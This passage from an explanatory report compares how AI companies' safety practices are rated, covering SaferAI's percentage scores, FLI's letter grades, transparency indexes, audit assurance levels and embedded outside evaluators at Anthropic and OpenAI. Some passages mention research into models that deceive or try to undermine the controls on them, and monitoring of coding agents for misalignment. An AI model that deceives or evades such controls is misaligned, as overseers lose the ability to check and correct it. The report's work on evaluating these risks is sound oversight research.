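| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Peer ceiling** | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

With 65 indicators, the average weight is about 1.5% of the total. If a company improved from 25% to 50% on an indicator of average weight, its total would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI is equivalent to fewer than three such improvements.

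Averaging also makes a single good answer hard to see in the total. Meta got the best score for describing unacceptable outcomes, 75%, but only 22% for risk tolerance as a whole. Almost every company got 0% on the other indicators in that group, such as whether it sought outside advice on its risk tolerance. Meta scored 27% for the whole domain and 21% overall.

The table describes frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the version SaferAI scored with version 3.0, which the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates to 24 February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026. The percentages above still show how the method works, but they should not be quoted as the current ranking.

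### The peer ceiling

The last row of the table shows the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it matched the best company on each indicator. SaferAI calculates it by replacing every *s* in the formula with the highest score among the twelve companies for that indicator and keeping the weights the same.

Suppose two hypothetical companies are rated on two equally weighted indicators. One scores 90 and 10, and the other scores 20 and 80. Both average 50, so they tie in a ranking. The peer ceiling, which averages the best score on each indicator, is (90 + 80) / 2 = 85. Each company could therefore gain 35 points by matching the other on the indicator where it scores lower.

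Anthropic ranks first among the real companies with 34%, but the ranking doesn't show whether that is close to the best score currently possible. The ceiling shows that Anthropic could gain about 17 of its missing 66 points by adopting provisions that other companies have already written. The remaining 49 points would require something that no company has put in its framework.

The good provisions are also scattered across companies. A company that matched the highest score in each domain would get (32 + 28 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 37.5%, well short of the 51% ceiling. The difference comes from companies that do well on one indicator and poorly on those around it. Cohere came last overall and scored 7% for risk identification, but it got the highest score of any company, 75%, for prioritizing the most severe and probable risks.

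How companies can improve seems to depend on the domain. In risk governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting one another's practices. In risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 28% and the median is 17%, so companies have little to copy from one another. Someone has to develop new practices, such as a way to show in advance that a safeguard keeps a risk below the stated tolerance.

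That 28% is probably too low. It equals OpenAI's own score for the domain, although OpenAI was far from the best on some of its indicators. For example, OpenAI scored 10% and G42 scored 90% on stating how secure a model must be at each level of capability. Substituting G42's score should raise the result above 28%, unless that indicator has almost no weight. The abstract of SaferAI's paper gives the overall ceiling as 54%, which, combined with the other three domain ceilings, would imply a more plausible figure of about 40% for this one. That would still be the lowest of the four, so the point about where companies can borrow from one another holds.

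SaferAI takes the ceiling as evidence that higher scores are feasible under current conditions. That is persuasive for individual provisions, since at least one company was willing to publish each of them, but less so for all 65 indicators together, because a small company may not have the staff to match its best rival on every one. One overgenerous score can also raise the ceiling, while one harsh score usually has no effect because another company's score is higher anyway.

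The ceiling can also move without any change in the company being judged. If Anthropic removed its testing schedule, the best score on that indicator would drop from 100% to Naver's 90%, and the ceiling would fall slightly. A company that measured its progress by its distance from the ceiling would then seem to have improved.

### Counting disclosures

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index uses a much simpler calculation. Wan and colleagues answer yes or no for each of 100 indicators, and every yes is worth one point. A score of 41 means that a company disclosed 41 of the 100 items, while SaferAI's percentages have no such plain meaning.

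Each yes-or-no indicator needs a threshold, and partial disclosures on the same side of it get the same score. For example, if raters converted SaferAI's risk tolerance scores to yes or no and required at least 50%, Meta and xAI would pass and Google DeepMind would fail. If they required 75%, xAI would fail too, even though it gave figures and Google DeepMind did not define its terms. Yes-or-no scoring saves raters from deciding between "partially" and "moderately", but the remaining pass-or-fail decision has larger consequences.

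Giving every indicator equal points doesn't give every subject equal weight either. If a rater wrote ten indicators about energy use and five about testing for dangerous capabilities, energy use would count twice as much toward the score. The number of indicators for a subject therefore determines its weight, whereas SaferAI's method sets weights explicitly.

Each company's score is based on one flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. For the 2025 edition, seven companies submitted transparency reports and the Stanford team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

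The mean score of 41 was 17 points lower than in 2024 but 4 points higher than in 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM scored 95, which was 10 points higher than the best score of the previous year. IBM's score raised the mean, since the other twelve companies averaged about 36.5.

The fall from 2024 is hard to interpret because the team added indicators, made several existing ones stricter and rated four companies for the first time, among them DeepSeek and xAI. A company could have disclosed as much as before and still lost points. Stanford University (2025), which gives the new mean as 40, also tells readers to keep the changed criteria in mind. SaferAI intends to keep its current method fixed so that it can track revisions to frameworks. But the indicators in a fixed method may become outdated as the technology changes, which was Stanford's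 reason for revising its own.

Some indicators lower every company's total score but leave the ranking almost unchanged. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that all thirteen companies share little or no information about the environmental and societal effects of their models. In SaferAI's ratings, all twelve companies got 0% for promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Raters still have good reason to publish such results, because they reveal gaps across the industry.

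### Weighting items by what they reveal

AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's scorecard, calculates its percentages from weighted items grouped into weighted categories. The arithmetic resembles SaferAI's, but AI Lab Watch covers more than safety frameworks. For example, it tracks published research on technical safety, and the Future of Life Institute reuses that tracking as evidence for its own grades.

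The larger difference is that Stein-Perlman's weights are also meant to reflect how much an item reveals about the company, so an item can count for more than its direct effect on safety would justify. Similarly, an exam question about a minor battle may carry many marks because students who can answer it usually know the rest of the period.

This is a sensible way to judge companies that keep most of their work private, but it makes the total harder to interpret. The score becomes partly an estimate of practices the rater has not seen, and its accuracy depends on whether visible practices correlate with hidden ones. Stein-Perlman's weights reflect one person's view of that correlation, and outsiders have little data to test it.

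AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also gave Google DeepMind 20%, but it gave Meta 21%, which it attributes to its narrower focus on written commitments. The matching scores for Google DeepMind are a coincidence, since SaferAI rates the contents of a document and AI Lab Watch rates a wider range of the company's work. AI Lab Watch's figures predate most of the current frontier models.

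## How letter grades are given

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers give each company one letter grade for a whole domain, whereas SaferAI's raters score each indicator. The institute's calculations begin only after the reviewers have assigned their grades.

### From evidence sheets to a letter

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use of AI. Its staff compiled a grading sheet for each domain, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public sources and a survey of the companies. For each indicator, the sheet gives a definition, a short explanation of why it matters and the findings on all nine companies. Under tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, Anthropic's entry on biological and chemical weapons covers the tests the company ran, its conclusion and its reasons,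 while DeepSeek's entry reads "Not Mentioned".

The sheets also summarise the relevant parts of the EU Code of Practice, three US state laws and Chinese regulation. FLI includes Chinese regulation because Chinese companies tend to follow government standards instead of publishing voluntary commitments. It tells reviewers to treat these summaries as context, not as a threshold for any grade.

Seven reviewers received the sheets. Most are academics in machine learning or AI governance, such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. One, Sneha Revanur, runs a youth-led campaign group. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and could add brief reasons and recommendations. FLI set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a risk assessment grade mainly on outside testing while another gave more weight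 to the company's own tests.

### What an A or an F means

FLI asks reviewers to grade against "absolute performance standards" instead of ranking the companies against one another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, prints the scales it gave reviewers. In two of the domains, the grades meant roughly the following:

| Grade | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
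|---|---|---|
| A | The company understands all the risks of its systems in detail, with outside verification. | The company has "strong quantitative guarantees" against catastrophe from superintelligent AI. |
| B | It tests very rigorously in every area of risk, with outside assurance. | Its strategy will very likely prevent such a catastrophe. |
| C | It makes a serious effort, with notable limitations. | Its strategy will probably prevent one. |
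| D | Its assessments are too weak to show how large the risks are. | Its strategy might reduce some large risks. |
| F | It "has not seriously engaged in risk assessment". | It has no strategy, or a useless one. |

FLI may have reworded the scales since, so these definitions are only a guide to the 2026 grades. They show that the same letter can mean very different things in different domains. The risk assessment scale describes work that a company has done, while the existential safety scale requires a forecast about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, which nobody has yet built. A reviewer who thinks no known method would control such a system can't give any company more than a D, however much research it does. No company would qualify for an A anyway, because the 2026 sheets record no public quantitative safety plan from any of the nine.

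The 2024 instructions also made an absolute standard harder to apply. The sheets used colour to mark the best and worst companies on some indicators, which encourages reviewers to compare companies with each other. FLI also told reviewers that industry leaders should meet a higher standard and that smaller companies would get a bonus of a third of a grade. It later dropped the bonus, which would not have changed the ranking.

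### Letters into numbers and back

FLI converts each reviewer's letter into a number using the grade points of American universities:

| A+ | A | A− | B+ | B | B− | C+ | C | C− | D+ | D | D− | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

If *m* reviewers grade a company in a domain and their letters are worth *g*₁ to *g*ₘ, the domain score is:

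*D* = (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₘ) / *m*

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores:

*S* = (*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*₆) / 6

Here is how four invented reviewers might grade one company's risk assessment:

| Reviewer | Main reason | Letter | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broad tests for dangerous capabilities | B | 3.0 |
| 2 | Good access for outside testers | B− | 2.7 |
| 3 | Solid tests but no independent review | C | 2.0 |
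| 4 | No trials with human participants | D | 1.0 |
| **Average** | | **C** | **2.175** |

The average becomes a C because a company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches, and 2.175 is between 2.0 (C) and 2.3 (C+). FLI doesn't state this rule, but all nine overall grades fit it. Four reviewers who each gave a C would have produced the same published letter, and a reader could not tell the two panels apart because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

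The conversion also lowers the score by 0.7 points for a drop from D− to F, compared with 0.3 or 0.4 points for any other one-step drop.

FLI calculates a company's overall score from its unrounded domain scores. Anthropic's six domain letters for 2026 average 2.55, lower than its published overall score of 2.66, because each domain score is rounded down when it is converted to a letter. The 2024 edition prints the domain scores, and Anthropic's six average 2.13, the same as its published overall score.

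### The Summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute published these results in July 2026:

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
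| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is listed as a C+ in one passage of the full report but as a C on the scorecard, and the C fits the conversion rule. No company got an A in any domain, and 18 of the 54 domain grades are Fs.

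Companies did best on information sharing, the only domain without an F. They did worst on existential safety, where six of the nine failed and the highest grade was a D+. The highest grade in that domain was also a D+ in 2024, and it was a D in the Winter 2025 edition, published by the Future of Life Institute.

According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies. Those companies scored above the rest because they had done more research and given more support to outside researchers. Reviewers did not simply count papers, since FLI lists 40 relevant publications since 2023 for Google DeepMind and 28 for OpenAI, yet OpenAI got the higher grade. OpenAI had also published details of how it monitors its own coding agents for signs of misalignment, which may have helped its grade.

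All three leaders got only a C+ in risk assessment because of common gaps. FLI reports that no company ran human uplift trials on the flagship model it assessed. Such trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. Almost no company had a fully independent review of its safety tests.

Differences in grades between domains are harder to interpret than differences between companies. Different panel members grade different domains, so existential safety may have had stricter graders as well as a harsher scale. In 2024, FLI chose one group of reviewers for existential safety and another for current harms. A strict group would lower every company's grade in its domain, which would distort comparisons between domains much more than the ranking of companies within a domain.

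### What reviewers can see that a checklist misses

The clearest example of the effect of expert discretion is the comparison between Google DeepMind and xAI in the current harms domain. This domain includes four sets of safety benchmarks, which are standardised tests of how models behave. The two companies have the same published averages on three of them (0.87, 0.77 and 0.57 out of 1), and xAI did better on the fourth. Averaging the benchmarks would therefore have put xAI level with Google DeepMind or slightly ahead.

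The reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C and xAI an F. They cited reports that xAI's Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale and that people had used it to create nude images of others, including minors. A reviewer can decide that incidents like these are serious enough to outweigh good results elsewhere. A scorecard with fixed weights could also include them, and FLI has an indicator for them, but if all nine indicators in the domain had equal weight, a company with the worst possible record on incidents could lose only a ninth of the available points for it.

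Discretion also helps when a company's conduct contradicts its documents. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on quality, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. A rater who checked only the policy's text would give Meta credit for protections that its staff may not be able to rely on.

### Objections to discretion

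The same freedom lets reviewers treat similar facts differently. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all dropped earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral also seek defence work. Yet FLI notes that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's case. They may have counted it against the others without saying so, but readers cannot check.

Reviewers can also give credit for things outside the domain they are grading. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a safety framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for safety frameworks, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework, got a D, only one step higher.

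Anthropic's grade for its framework is even harder to explain. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, weakened its promise to pause development unilaterally. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But Anthropic's grade in this domain rose from a C+ in Winter 2025 to a B−. The reviewers did praise the new framework's detail and its provisions for outside review, which may have outweighed the weaker promise. The panel also gained a new member between the editions. Readers see only a domain letter and a few comments, so they can't tell whether the retreat lowered the grade, or by how much.

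Some grades also depend on which safety research a reviewer expects to work. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Anthropic has made interpretability central to its research, so a reviewer who expects it to work would probably grade the company higher on the same evidence. Describing an A or a B more clearly would not settle that disagreement.

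Critics may also object to who does the judging. FLI campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and chooses the panel. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said of the latest results that companies are "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). One reviewer, David Krueger, calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" on the web page FLI published with the grades. One of the information sharing indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, so it measures agreement with a policy as well as openness.

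People who have studied these risks for years are unlikely to be neutral about them, but strong views don't make a judgement wrong. FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it acknowledges that their backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". A company that thinks FLI exaggerates the danger still has good reason to discount the grade it receives for existential safety, but less reason to discount a finding that it has published no whistleblowing policy.

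Percentage scores also depend on judgement, but SaferAI's approach produces a score for each indicator that a critic can look up and dispute. FLI could keep its expert panel and allow similar scrutiny by publishing a grade for each indicator and the weight each reviewer gave it.

### A rubric between the two

In 2024 Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, working with the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a more structured way to give letter grades. Their rubric applies only to safety frameworks, so it covers the subject of one of FLI's six domains. It has seven criteria, each with its own grade from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. The criteria address three questions:

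- **Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?** Graders assess its credibility and robustness.
- **Will the company follow it?** Graders assess feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which concerns whether the people responsible have what they need to carry it out.
- **Can outsiders tell?** Graders assess transparency and external scrutiny.

FLI leaves reviewers to decide how much each of these qualities matters and to combine them in a single letter, which can be difficult. To earn a C on its 2024 scale, a framework had to "probably protect society" from unacceptable risk and also have an outside oversight mechanism that encouraged compliance, so a framework with excellent safeguards and no outside oversight didn't fit any grade. The rubric grades each quality separately, so the same framework could get an A for robustness and an F for external scrutiny.

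The rubric's designers suggest three ways to apply it. In a survey, experts grade a framework independently, much as FLI's panel does. In a Delphi study, they grade in several rounds, and between rounds they see a summary of one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. This could reveal that experts disagreed because one of them had missed some evidence, but it may also push them towards the majority view. In an audit, an assessor examines the company more closely, ideally with access to internal documents and staff. An audit would suit the compliance questions best, because an assessor can't tell from a framework's text whether the company follows it.

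No published rating appears to have applied the whole rubric. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) drew on the centre's work by including "adherence" and "assurance" among the headings for its evidence on safety frameworks, but reviewers gave the whole domain a single letter grade. FLI has since adopted SaferAI's four domains as its headings.

The rubric would also leave graders a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues object that broad criteria such as "robustness" are important but don't specify which practices would meet them. A company that got a C for robustness might not know what to change, while a low score on one of SaferAI's 65 indicators points to a specific gap. Stelling and colleagues expect frameworks that score well on their indicators to do well under broader rubrics too, but nobody appears to have graded the same frameworks both ways.

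## What evidence raters can see

A maturity tier depends on whether a company follows its own safety framework, which is one of the hardest things for an outsider to find out. To reach level 3 on the forecasting scale that Homewood and colleagues propose, a company must describe its forecasting process fully and follow it consistently. A rater can check the description in a published document, but to check that the company follows the process, the rater would need to see dated past forecasts and some sign that managers used them.

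A percentage score can rest on much less evidence. SaferAI's 34% for Anthropic is a rating of a policy's text, which anyone can read. FLI's letter grades fall in between. They also cover what companies do, but reviewers see only the conduct that a company discloses or someone else exposes.

### Documents, surveys and internal records

| Rating | What the rater examines | What this can establish |
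|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's percentages | Published safety frameworks | What a company has committed to in writing |
| FLI's letter grades | Public documents, benchmark results, journalism and a company survey | What a company reports doing, plus some conduct that others have uncovered |
| A CMMI appraisal | Internal records and interviews with staff | Whether people carry out a process in the projects that the appraisers sample |

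SaferAI's 2024 ratings drew on everything the companies had published, including research papers and model cards, which describe a model and how its developer tested it. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for dropping everything except frameworks. First, large companies publish more, so a wider search would favour them. Second, model cards vary in depth, even between models from the same company. Third, a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a paper may describe something a company did once. In 2022, for instance, Anthropic described open-ended attempts by testers to make its models misbehave. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a rater can't tell whether the company still does it.

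Raters relying on public documents would struggle to verify almost every requirement of a maturity tier. A model card can show that a company tested one model thoroughly in one month, but a tier requires it to do so routinely.

FLI accepts this uncertainty so that it can consider a wider range of evidence. Its staff read system cards (longer versions of model cards), policies, interviews and testimony to governments, and use investigative journalism to find practices that companies have not disclosed. In April 2026 they also sent each company 35 questions, many of them about whistleblowing. FLI also asked about each outside evaluator's ties to the company, including financial ones. FLI reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, out of nine companies surveyed. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and it was the first time xAI had failed to reply.

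The four companies that didn't reply all finished in the bottom five. They may have worse practices, or they may have stayed silent for other reasons and given reviewers less to credit. FLI concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. It can't verify what companies tell it and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes.

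Some practices are hidden from raters. FLI does not assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. It looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their models, but a company could test its models' hacking skills very well and still store the weights carelessly. Protecting weights is also one of the best candidates for a gate, so a rater who relies on public evidence would find a gate hardest to apply where it would be most useful.

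Assessors of software companies have had better access from the start. Those who visited US Air Force contractors under the 1987 method could notice when a company described a process that its project teams ignored. None of the main scorecards of AI companies is based on that kind of access.

### Commitments and practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a score based on a company's framework can be too low if the company manages risk better than the framework suggests, or too high if the company writes an excellent framework and ignores it. Their example of a company ignoring its framework is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI takes frameworks at face value, so this omission could not reduce xAI's score.

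SaferAI has a partial defence against the first error. It chose indicators for practices that it thinks companies should document publicly, so a company that keeps good practices private still falls short of that standard. A low score therefore means that the company's framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a fair criticism of the framework, but it doesn't show that the company's actual risk management is inadequate.

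The second error is also less likely to be corrected. A company that does more than it writes can raise its score by publishing more, but one that does less has no reason to reveal it. California's SB 53 may help a little, since it allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is legally unclear. Without independent audits, they write, outsiders can't tell the two kinds of company apart.

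These errors are more damaging to a tier than to a percentage. If xAI breaks a promise, its 16% is still an accurate score for the text of its framework, even if readers take it to mean more. But a rater who had placed xAI in a tier that requires consistent practice would be wrong.

A company may keep all its commitments and still have made the wrong ones. SaferAI says it assesses whether commitments are present, not whether the processes behind them are good. For example, a company could earn credit for committing to outside audits and then choose auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems. SaferAI's seven-point scale distinguishes detailed commitments from vague ones, but a detailed plan can still be bad. To judge quality, SaferAI would need internal documents and data on whether safeguards work as intended.

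Stelling and colleagues suggest that moving from the median of 18% to the peer ceiling of 51% could substantially improve safety, if better frameworks correlate with lower risk. That assumption is plausible, but raters can't test it from the frameworks alone, because they contain no measurements of the remaining risk.

### Levels of confidence in an audit

Auditors with access to internal information can answer some of these questions, but how far readers should trust their answers depends on what the auditors saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this explicit. Each level includes the access granted at the levels below it and adds more.

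| Level | Time and access | Reliance on the company's statements | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions of one system from outside and sees some internal documents about it. | Heavy. The auditor takes most statements at face value. | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
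| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more. The auditor sees parts of the systems' inner workings, test logs and decision records, and interviews staff. | Partial. Company documents guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on evidence the auditor gathers. | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. The auditor has full access to all models and may examine any system, process or decision. | Slight. The auditor directly verifies every important part of the company's safety argument. | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
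| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections. | None that matters. The auditor allows for a company that is actively trying to cheat. | Entirely new methods of evasion, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

An auditor at AAL-1 can read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Raters can infer little about the rest of the company from this conclusion, which quickly goes out of date.

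At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. The auditor also compares release checklists and records of decisions with what staff say in interviews. This is the lowest level at which Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to detect gaps between stated policy and actual practice, and only in the areas examined. It is also the level closest to a CMMI appraisal. A maturity tier for an AI company would therefore need at least this much access. SaferAI's and FLI's evidence falls short even of AAL-1, since neither has privileged access to the companies' systems.

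Deception becomes the main concern at the top two levels. At AAL-3, continuous monitoring and records of computing power should reveal any large undisclosed training run. Someone other than the company must also pay the auditor. AAL-4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties, and might one day let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, and neither was feasible when the proposal appeared in January. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which assess AI models and stand to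 gain work if companies follow the advice.

These levels describe how confident an auditor is in a conclusion, not how good a company's practices are. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. That company would have an AAL-3 audit and might deserve the lowest maturity tier, while a company with excellent practices might have had only an AAL-1 audit. A company that advertised "AAL-3" as a safety rating would therefore be misleading its customers.

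### Assessors inside the companies

In 2026, frontier AI companies began giving outside evaluators more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In September, frontier AI companies went further, committing to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

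Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving such access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to study the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

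On 5 November, METR published its first results from a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, over eleven weeks, METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

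According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. In the private version, the company was less certain and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rater with only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

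Readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic declined to provide the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, accepted in the reply that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

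OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access is narrower. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

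The terms differ from one assessor to another:

- **Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI tests its models for behaviour such as deception. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves its staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.
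- **Apollo Research** has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, as it explains in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.
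- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and may set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

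### Whether inside access could support tiers

An assessor inside a company can see the kind of evidence that tiers require. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the way a company handles and supervises a model often matters as much to the risk as the model's own properties. For example, a risk can depend on whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it uses its models. An assessor who can read the logs and question the engineers could check this and rate the monitoring process on a maturity scale.

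A tier would also suit the confidentiality rules. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk at Anthropic, even though it had to withhold most of the best evidence. An assessor could probably publish a statement that a company is at level 3 for monitoring, because it would reveal very little to competitors. But readers could not check the rating and would have to trust the assessor.

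However, the current arrangements would not support a tier for a whole company. METR's work at Anthropic resembles an AAL-2 audit in its length, interviews and use of internal records, but it addressed one question about the speed of research. At OpenAI, the assessors are examining particular models, tests and safeguards. Nobody has announced a review of how either company carries out its whole safety framework. The visits are also short, and a team that stays for eleven weeks may not see a quarterly process run, so it would have to rely on the company's records of earlier quarters.

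Comparing companies would be harder still. If one company opened its records and another allowed only limited access, the second might get a lower tier because its assessors could confirm less. A rater could address this by publishing the assurance level beside the tier, for example "level 3 for incident response, from an AAL-2 audit", and by giving no tier where there is too little evidence. Several companies will sometimes take part in the same assessment, as four did in METR's exercise in early 2026, but five of the nine companies in FLI's index were not included.

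## How weights and combination rules change the result

A rater with full access to a company's records would still have to combine many findings into one result. On SaferAI's published scores, Anthropic ranks first under the usual combination rule, but OpenAI ranks first under three others.

### Four combination rules

Suppose a company scores *D*₁ to *D*ₙ in *n* domains, with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ that add up to 1. These four rules allow different amounts of compensation:

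- **Weighted arithmetic mean:** *A* = *w*₁*D*₁ + *w*₂*D*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*D*ₙ. SaferAI uses this rule, which allows full compensation. With equal weights, a company that loses ten points in one domain can make up for it by gaining ten in any other.
- **Weighted geometric mean:** *G* = *D*₁^*w*₁ × *D*₂^*w*₂ × … × *D*ₙ^*w*ₙ, where ^ means "to the power of". With four equal weights, this is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together. It allows partial compensation, because a lost point costs more where the score is already low. A zero in any domain makes the whole result zero.
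- **Minimum:** *M* = min(*D*₁, *D*₂, …, *D*ₙ). Only the lowest score counts, so there is no compensation and the weights have no effect.
- **Gate:** the company passes if *D*ᵢ ≥ *g* in every domain *i* that has a gate. Strength elsewhere can't offset a miss, and a company gains nothing by scoring far above *g*.

Anthropic's scores show how the geometric mean gives more weight to gains in a weak domain. Anthropic scored 21% for risk analysis and evaluation and 49% for governance. An extra point in either domain raises the arithmetic mean by the same amount, but an extra point in risk analysis and evaluation raises the geometric mean about 2.3 times as much (49/21) as an extra point in governance.

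### The rules applied to SaferAI's scores

SaferAI publishes only the arithmetic mean. The other results below are recalculated from its domain scores. These scores are listed in the order risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

| Company | Domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | At least 25 in every domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
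| Anthropic | 26, 21, 41, 49 | 34.25 | 32.4 | 21 | No |
| OpenAI | 32, 28, 38, 35 | 33.25 | 33.0 | 28 | Yes |
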